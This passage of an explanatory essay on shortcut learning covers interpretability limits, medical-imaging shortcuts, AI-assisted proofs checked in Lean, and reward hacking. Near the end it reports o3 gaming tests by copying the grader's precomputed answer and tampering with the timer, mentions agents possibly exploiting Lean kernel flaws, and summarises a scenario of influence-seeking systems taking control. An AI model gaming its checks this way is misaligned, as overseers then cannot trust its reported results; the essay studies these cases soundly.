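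Fitting ellipses predicts orbits accurately, so it is a shortcut only if the model is also meant for something ellipses don't help with, such as answering questions about forces. The experiment shows that a general-purpose network can learn either rule. But the researchers already knew Newton's law when they chose a limit that suited it, and someone looking for an unknown law would not know which limit to set.

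### What the tools miss

Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Their readable substitute reproduces the original model imperfectly and does not explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. In the example about opposites, the method could not trace a crucial step from "opposite" to "large" because it went through attention. The circuits show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

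Researchers can also mislabel a feature. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation system whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. If a neuron responds to all of them, researchers cannot tell from this data whether it detects doctors or men. Only a neuron that detects doctors would suggest that the system infers a person's sex from their job. Researchers can thus confuse two features that always appear together, as a classifier can confuse cows with grass. Lee and colleagues also report that the same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that several different features can seem to cause the same behaviour. They regard many heat maps as aids to intuition rather than claims that an experiment could refute.

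Researchers can also miss a structure by looking for it in the wrong terms, so a failed search is weak evidence that the structure is absent. In the original Othello study, linear probes did poorly at finding the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that they work well if the categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty" rather than "black", "white" and "empty". The model had encoded each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

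Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes this change at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar one at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but it now concentrates more on work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less.

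Some researchers are still optimistic about the original aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues for the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, the arithmetic studies show that knowing what each neuron responds to would not settle whether the neurons together carry out a general method.

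### Whether heuristics can add up to understanding

"Filter" is a fair description of the defect detector, which measured differences between pictures and could not separate scratches from noise. But a filter removes things from its input, so the word poorly describes the path from Dallas to Austin, where the circuit produces an intermediate result, Texas, that was never in the input. The Othello model likewise builds a board from a list of moves. Critics could define "filter" broadly enough to cover these cases, but it would then apply to almost any computation that makes predictions.

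"A set of heuristics" is a closer description, at least for arithmetic, but it omits how the heuristics combine. In the addition circuit, two rules that cannot add on their own together produce exact sums wherever the estimate is good enough. Within that range, nobody could tell the circuit from correct addition by its answers alone. People who add in columns also rely on a memorised table of one-digit sums, but they have a rule for carrying that lets them use the table on numbers of any length. Neither arithmetic study found an equivalent rule inside the models.

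Overlapping heuristics can therefore amount to understanding, in the sense of still performing well when the regularities change, but only over the range where they keep working together. In the original orbit model they did not. It predicted positions very accurately, but the force laws implied by its answers contradicted one another from one sample to the next. Someone who defines understanding as having a single compact rule would have to deny it to the addition circuit as well, and to a person who adds reliably by estimating and checking the last digit.

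## Shortcuts found in medical AI

A rule that works only over a limited range is a practical problem in medicine, because developers often train a model on one group of patients and hope to use it on another. Medicine also has the best-documented record of shortcuts in systems meant for real use. Most of this evidence is observational. Researchers chose the misleading backgrounds in the Waterbirds pictures, but they have to discover the misleading cues in medical images, which come from the way hospitals work.

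### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

Internal validation tests a medical model on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data. External validation uses images from other hospitals. For both, researchers usually report the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

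Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

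The internal score was high partly because the two training hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would rank a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia in about 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of pairs, and tie in another 25%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test images.

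A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained a network to do so, and it correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right were a strong clue. But nearly three quarters of the regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have prevented the network from identifying it.

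To test whether networks use a patient's hospital to predict disease when disease rates differ between hospitals, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
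|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Making the hospital a better predictor of the diagnosis raised the model's score on internal data and lowered its score on external data. This is the study's strongest evidence because it comes from an experiment.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 showed that the combined internal score was inflated, but was not evidence that the network was worse at finding pneumonia in a new place. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so it ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital. Networks trained at only one of the two hospitals also did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital, though each did worse at the other one. Indiana had only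 39 images with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise.

A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. Another network correctly identified every portable X-ray from Mount Sinai as coming from either the emergency department or an inpatient ward. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the differences between the images only when they looked through them afterwards.

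### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In 2020, several research groups reported that their neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many took their images of COVID-19 patients from one collection and their images of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a data set of this kind. Its 408 COVID-19 images came from journal articles and websites, and its 112,120 other images came from the NIH, which had taken them years before the pandemic. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the images, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

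DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on this data the same way as the published ones, then tested them on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better. Some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs of the disease, so the researchers also counted only the cases in which a radiologist had noted such signs, but the drop in performance remained.

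Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of images and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers tested the letters' effect by swapping them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. Each swap moved the network's estimate towards the diagnosis the added letter usually accompanied, and by much more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, also raised the estimated chance of disease.

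Choosing more similar sources did not solve the problem. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on two Spanish collections from the same region, the networks again did well on internal tests and poorly on external ones. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for two cues, sharpness and contrast, which were present in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish COVID-19 images from one of those three, BIMCV. A collection can evidently lack some cues and still introduce others when researchers combine it with images from elsewhere.

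External validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays had passed through the chest, at hospitals they had not trained on. If either was correlated with COVID-19 at both the training and external hospitals, it could raise the external score. Zech and colleagues give the clearer example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays with that diagnosis show the tube. A network that detected tubes could pass tests at hospitals everywhere and still miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, those in an emergency department who have not yet been treated.

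Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 network with an AUC of 0.76 on one group of patients and 0.67 on another group from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year later. The disease, the patients or the way staff took X-rays might have changed in that time.

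### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99.

The researchers could not find out how the networks identified patients' race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached about 0.65. The networks could still identify race after the researchers had filtered out so much of the coarse structure that radiologists could not tell the pictures were X-rays. A ninth of the image was usually enough. A developer who wanted to hide race from a network would therefore have no obvious feature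 to remove.

This result may not apply to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that these predictions generalized to another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well. They seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

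Gichoya and colleagues deliberately trained their networks to predict race, so their results do not show that a network trained to find disease uses race. They acknowledge that they did not establish new differences in accuracy between racial groups. Yet they write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, which their experiments did not test. Earlier work they cite found that X-ray models wrongly called Black patients and women healthy more often than white patients and men. But unequal errors can have many causes, and a different test is needed to find out whether the models' use of race is one of them.

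### Encoding an attribute and relying on it

A network encodes an attribute such as age if someone can recover it from the network's internal features. It relies on the attribute if the information affects its answers. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, devised a way to separate the two:

1. They train a network to detect a disease, freeze its features, and train a simple predictor to estimate the patient's age from them. A small error means that the network encodes age strongly.
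2. They train many more versions with an extra output that predicts age. Depending on the setting, this output pushes the shared features to carry more information about age or less.
3. For each version, they measure how much the rates of detected cases and false alarms change with the patient's age.
4. They check whether the versions that encode age more strongly also have more unequal error rates. If so, the network was probably using age as a shortcut.

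Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a good model may use it. Brown and colleagues therefore count its use as a shortcut only if it makes error rates less equal between groups without making the model much more accurate.

The researchers first applied the test to networks that detect fluid around the lungs. In the original data, patients with the condition were about three years older on average than those without it, and the rank correlation between encoding and inequality was 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers dropped examples to widen the age gap to 11 years, and it was no longer significant when they matched the ages.

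The same experiment shows that how well a network encodes age is a poor guide to how much it relies on age. Some networks trained on the altered data sets could predict age equally well, with an average error of about nine years. Among these, the error rates of networks trained on the biased data changed by an average of 47% per decade of the patient's age, compared with 1.6% for those trained on the matched data.

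Brown and colleagues found a shortcut based on race in networks that detect an enlarged heart, and some versions had more equal error rates with no loss of accuracy. They found no shortcut for acne in a network that recognises skin conditions. The network encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients, but the correlation between the two was 0.18 and not statistically significant. They suggest that acne may look different in older people or that the training data contained too few examples. The acne result is not clear-cut, since 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for fluid around the lungs.

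### Corrections at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the same problem on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They focused on how often the networks missed a condition, or called a sick patient healthy, in different groups of patients. The gaps between age groups were as large as 30%.

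Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise healthy X-rays, and 0.59 for sex when it was to find a collapsed lung. Brown and colleagues saw little relation between encoding and inequality, but the results are compatible because they compared networks trained on different data, whereas Yang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data for the same task. But Yang and colleagues' networks differed in their general training settings, so the correlation is weaker evidence of reliance than Brown and colleagues' deliberate changes to the encoding.

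Several corrections worked well on the Boston data, including the group-robust training that Sagawa and colleagues had tested on Waterbirds and a method that penalised features that revealed the patient's group. Both could close the gaps with little loss in AUC, although the fairer networks sometimes did worse in other respects. For example, their risk estimates could become less trustworthy for one group than another.

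The networks with the best overall accuracy in Boston also tended to be the most accurate at new hospitals, but fairness was much less predictable. The researchers looked at 16 combinations of task and attribute. In five, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relation was only weakly positive. Fairness largely carried over in the other eight.

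One network trained on Stanford X-rays wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy about equally often when tested there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women than for men.

A developer may have to choose a network without any data from the new hospital where it will be used. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the network that encoded the least about a patient's group led to smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital, on average across 42 comparisons. They do not recommend this for every disease, because a patient's attributes can be a cause. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for instance, so a model that ignored it would be worse.

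### Pathology slides and clinical notes

Pathologists examine stained slices of a tumour under a microscope, and often need a separate laboratory test to find out which mutations it has. Developers hope AI models can predict the test result from the slices. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, found that these models learn the signals of several tumour features mixed together, because the features tend to occur together. The analysis covered 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or womb cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions* (2026).

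Mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability, a sign that a tumour cannot repair its DNA properly, so a model can predict the mutation from signs of the instability. It will then be wrong when only one of them is present. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports that accuracy fell substantially when researchers tested models within a single subgroup, such as only tumours with the instability. Zech and colleagues' network likewise scored lower on each hospital's data than on both hospitals' data combined. Some of the cancer models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for predictions from the tumour's grade alone, which pathologists already assess by eye.

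External validation may not expose this shortcut, because the two features also occur together in patients at other hospitals. Testing within subgroups can expose it, but only for features that someone has recorded. The cue is also a real property of tumours, and could be good enough to prioritise patients for the laboratory test. Fayyaz Minhas, one of the researchers, said in the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning* that the work was "not a condemnation of AI in pathology".

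Slides can carry cues from the laboratory as well. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for testing a system that grades prostate biopsies, warns that different scanners had digitised slides from patient groups with different proportions of severe cancer. A model could therefore learn to associate the look of a scanner's images with a grade. The developers set out steps to counter this before the test. One data set can also contain several shortcuts. Achara and colleagues found groups of images with different shortcut regions and error rates in collections of chest X-rays, skin photographs and pathology slides. They used these groups to find images that a model was likely to get wrong.

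Changing a single word can change a language model's answer about a clinical note. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They asked each question twice, changing only the patient's stated gender. They judged gender irrelevant to all 16 diagnoses because the summary contained the evidence, but the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, with the highest rate for high blood pressure. The researchers did not edit the summaries to match, so the stated gender may sometimes have contradicted the text, which could explain some of the changes.

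Their correction tracks which answer the model favours at successive layers and uses this to decide whether to adjust the final answer. It reduced the rate for high blood pressure from 53.5% to 38.0% and for diabetes from 35.1% to 21.5%. They tested only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Sakib and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which changing the patient's gender or race affected GPT-4's ability to rank the correct diagnosis first in 37% of cases. GPT-4 is also well behind current models.

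### Prototypes, real information and systems that held up

None of these studies tested an approved device in routine care. Zech and colleagues built their own pneumonia networks, and DeGrave and colleagues trained copies of the published COVID-19 models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a review a year into the pandemic found no radiology models fit for clinical use, and it names shortcut learning as a major reason. The published COVID-19 models are therefore unlikely to have harmed many patients. The best-known failure in routine care came from the designers' choice to have an algorithm predict health costs as a proxy for medical need.

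However, the lack of documented shortcuts in approved devices is not very reassuring. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation and relied on the developer's own assessment. Testing also remains narrow in some fields. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a review from July 2026, found that most studies of AI for kidney tumours still used past records from a single centre.

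We also cannot use published cases to estimate how common shortcuts are. A striking failure is easier to publish than a model that worked as expected, but developers have good reason to publish their successes and leave other results unpublished.

Some of the cues in these studies would be useful to a doctor. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five. At Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate was 34.2%, a patient with the shadow has a 72% chance of pneumonia. At the NIH, where the rate was 1.2%, the chance is about 6%. A network that took account of the hospital would therefore be right to give different answers for similar lungs, as long as it was used only at those two hospitals and their rates did not change. Elsewhere its estimates could be badly wrong. Part of the difference between the rates may also reflect record-keeping, because the method used for Mount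 Sinai counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

Other systems have performed well in external tests. Zech and colleagues cite networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs, with AUCs between 0.889 and 0.983 at outside hospitals. *Role of AI and digital pathology for colorectal immuno-oncology* describes a model that detects microsatellite instability in bowel cancer from slides, with an AUC of 0.96 in external tests on 771 and 805 patients. The models' cues therefore worked in new places, though Dawood and colleagues' findings are a reason to test the slide model within subgroups too.

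Researchers can also test whether doctors do better with a system's help. Gichoya and colleagues cite a randomised trial at several centres in which an AI algorithm improved radiologists' assessments of skeletal age. Such a trial is more informative than a high benchmark score, since even a text-only model beat radiologists on benchmark questions about X-rays without seeing the images. A trial can show that a system helps doctors even if nobody knows which cues the system uses.

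## What the strongest systems show: new proofs and gamed tests

A mathematical proof is easier to judge than a medical system because people can check each step. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But testers have also caught capable models cheating, and at least one correctly identified, when asked, that it had not done what the user wanted.

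### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(*x*), estimates π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*. For a million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error:

|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| ≤ *C* √*x* ln *x*

for some constant *C* and every *x* from 2 upwards.

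On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes who did what. The proof adapts an argument by Stepanov that settles a similar question for polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on the fact that polynomials can have repeated roots, which have no obvious counterpart in whole numbers. Alpöge had a simplified case in which two ideas worked well together, and steered the work towards a real case that resembled it. Claude then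 proposed imitating repeated roots with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length *X*, it suggested a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge expected to astonish fellow mathematicians. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result amazing but denied that current AI could have reached it alone. That is fair, since this was joint work and cannot show what Claude would have done without a gifted mathematician choosing the direction. Marcus also pointed out how much the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people had spent years writing in Lean. Marcus had heard of no new technique in the proof, but this is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's account of the theta lifts.

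### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result from the month before is better evidence of what a model can do by itself. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem that gives a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. There are 2ⁿ ways to set *n* variables, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that no algorithm could escape this kind of growth. For some fixed *c* greater than zero, every algorithm would need at least 2 to the power *cn* steps. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains how an OpenAI model refuted it. The model's algorithm takes a number of steps that is roughly 2 to the power of a constant times

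*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

However small *c* is, this exponent falls below *cn* once *n* is large enough. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support, though some may still be true.

Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, while writing 14 million tokens. People had posed the problem, and the paper cites 92 earlier works, but nobody helped the model find the core algorithm. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

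The new method is useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. This makes the result stronger evidence on whether models only filter data, because nobody could have noticed the speed-up by timing the algorithm on real formulas, so the model cannot have learned it as a regularity in such data.

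### Why a checked proof leaves little room for a shortcut

A pattern can hold in every case anyone has examined and still be false. For every *x* tried from 2 upwards, the estimate li(*x*) is larger than the number of primes up to *x*. A system trained on those cases would predict that it always is. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often, and the lowest known reversal is near a number with more than 300 digits.

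A proof has to cover the cases that nobody has examined. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Someone might believe it after trying 4 + 6 and 10 + 12, but a proof has to go through steps like these:

1. An even number is twice some whole number, so call the two numbers 2*k* and 2*m*.
2. Their sum is 2*k* + 2*m*, which equals 2(*k* + *m*).
3. This is twice a whole number, so it is even.

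*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. It rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones, no matter how plausible the step looks or how often it has worked before.

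A proof that passes Lean's check may still prove a different theorem from the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. A natural way of writing it in Lean allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake when no proof could succeed, but a model could prove a statement that was accidentally too weak and appear to have proved much more.

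In October, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its results. Xena counted about 38 cases where the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead.

The Riemann hypothesis was much safer in this respect, because experts had already written and vetted its statement for Mathlib. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued by the Lean and Mathlib communities the day after the release, certifies that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools had compared the code with Mathlib's statement. Szeider also confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement about 3-SAT expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound on the running time.

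The kernel could also contain a mistake, and in 2026 that became a practical concern. AI agents are good at finding software flaws, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two reports from August on flaws in Lean's kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people wondered whether an agent might exploit such a flaw instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless asked. Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, including one with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction.

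The checks on the Riemann proof were therefore unusually thorough. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the release that two independently written kernels had accepted the whole proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude, which six kernels accepted in Rubinstein's tests.

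Mathematicians can thus be sure that the hypothesis is true before they understand why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on the Lean code for thirteen steps. Complexity theorists are further along in understanding the 3-SAT result, for which Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days.

### What the proofs refute

The proofs refute any version of the strong claim that sets a limit on what these systems can produce. A system that could only return what is typical of its training data would not have produced a valid algorithm that complexity theorists had widely assumed could not exist. Under Geirhos and colleagues' rule, sceptics should name a shortcut that would explain a success. The obvious candidates here are a misstated theorem and a flaw in the kernel, and the checks covered both. The measurement argument is that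 a high score need not reflect the ability a test is named after. It also has little force here, because mathematicians wanted the proofs themselves and were not using them as a proxy for something else.

Marcus compares the Riemann result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory and calls it brute force. But if a proof required only 100 decisions, with ten reasonable options for each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a model that wrote 14 million tokens could try almost none of them. Lean can reject invalid steps, but a valid step may still lead nowhere, so the model must have been choosing its steps well.

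In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow notes that the model behind OpenAI's October results solved fewer than 10% of the problems it attempted. Those failures don't cancel the evidence from the famous open problems it did solve. Predictions of a limit on AI's abilities have also proved unreliable. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic and was far from being able to fill in the details of his own informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He still expects that settling P versus NP, the field's central question, will take techniques that AI won't invent on its own.

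Several other claims survive the new proofs. Searle's argument assumes from the start that the machine answers perfectly, so no theorem the machine proves can refute it. Bender and Koller's argument also largely holds, because formal proof is unusually well suited to a system that knows only form. The kernel checks a proof without connecting its symbols to anything in the world, and nobody credits it with understanding. Finding a proof is far harder than checking one, but neither requires connecting words to physical objects.

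The weak claim, that systems often rely on the wrong cues, still stands. A model may prove a theorem about primes and still rely on the hospital's lettering when it reads an X-ray. Marcus makes the related point that mathematics, unlike medicine and business, has a way of checking answers that is almost impossible to game. This deserves more weight than the comparison with chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws a more alarming conclusion from much the same observation. He argues that if these methods work for anything people can definitely test, they should also work for building better AI.

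### Reward hacking

Most tests are easier to game than Lean. Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward or test in a way that defeats its purpose. A well-known example is a program Tom Murphy VII wrote in 2013 to play Nintendo games. It used a recording of a person playing to find values in the console's memory that tended to rise, then searched for button presses that would raise them further. In Tetris, the player loses when the falling blocks pile up to the top of the screen. Murphy's program stacked them badly, and just before the block that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. Nothing in the program represented the idea of playing well, so pausing didn't conflict with any better aim it had.

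Recent cases are harder to explain that way. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, described several in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code. It searched the running grading program for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. It also interfered with the timer. On one set of research engineering tasks, o3 tried to game the test in about 30% of its runs, compared with under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. The rate seems to be higher in the first set because o3 could see the scoring code there.

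METR then asked o3 whether its approach matched what the user had wanted. It answered no ten times out of ten.

That answer calls for caution because the question may sound like an accusation, and a model might say no to it even after honest work. Models' reports about themselves can also be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the 1 in a sum that it had done another way. But METR asked o3 what a user would want, not how o3 itself worked, and o3 answered correctly. The answers don't show whether o3 took any account of the user's wishes while it was cheating.

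### An agent that learned when to search from a label

A shortcut can also affect what an agent does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward only for a correct final answer. They attached a cue to every factual question, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index. The cue contained no information about whether a search was necessary. They then tested the model on maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched the web.

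| Cue | Harder maths, without → with cue | School arithmetic, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Instruction on how to format the answer | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

When the researchers trained the model without any cue, adding one at test time raised the rate by no more than 1.8 points. With the web-index label, the model searched on 40.1% of the arithmetic problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label, so anyone who looked only at the final answers would probably have missed the problem.

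The opposite arrangement produced no clear shortcut. Code-like cues attached to the maths problems in training barely affected how often the model ran Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues connect this to progress in training, where accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% while accuracy on the maths hardly changed. They conclude that an agent forms such shortcuts only for a tool it has learned to use well, and that better agents may therefore be more susceptible.

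"Competence" has a narrow sense here, since the model could already solve about 90% of the school arithmetic before this training. A simpler reading is that searching increased the reward on the factual questions, so training strengthened whatever accompanied a search, including the label. Running Python increased the reward only a little, so training had little to strengthen. The cue's meaning also mattered, because code-like cues attached to the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. The cue's reliability mattered too. For the formatting instruction, the effect was clear when at least 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, and it vanished at 70%.

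The remedy was to grade the decision to use a tool as well as the answer. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each use was necessary, and the reward became

(1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary uses).

Searches on maths problems then fell to 0.3% or less, with no loss of accuracy. The researchers report these results only for maths, so the model may partly have learned never to search on maths problems. They also ran each experiment only once, on a model far weaker than the leading ones of 2026.

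### Ignorance, and knowledge of the intent

A model may take a shortcut because it has learned nothing better, like the network that sorted stars from moons by position. It may also take one even though it can state what people intended, like o3. Only the first kind of shortcut is evidence that a model lacks understanding.

O3's answers to METR are evidence that it understood the request, but they leave open how well it understood the programming. It may have known what the user wanted and still been unable to write code that ran as fast as the task required.

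Many cases fall somewhere in between. The networks that misclassified waterbirds on land backgrounds had learned what the birds look like but gave more weight to the background, and they had no way to represent what their makers wanted. The searching agent could do arithmetic without the web, but nobody asked it whether the searches were necessary. The frontier models that described missing images are just as hard to classify. To sort such cases, researchers need to do more than record the failure. They can ask the model what the task was for, tell it to use the intended method, or change the reward and see how quickly the behaviour changes.

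The two kinds of shortcut also need different remedies. More varied data can teach a network that cows sometimes stand on beaches, but it helps much less when a model can already identify what the user wants and has learned that something else scores higher. In the essay *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, described where this second problem could lead. Training rewards whatever people can measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, reported crimes may fall even if crime does not. Training may also produce systems that seek influence and behave well mainly because it earns them trust. Christiano warned that such systems could eventually take control away from people.

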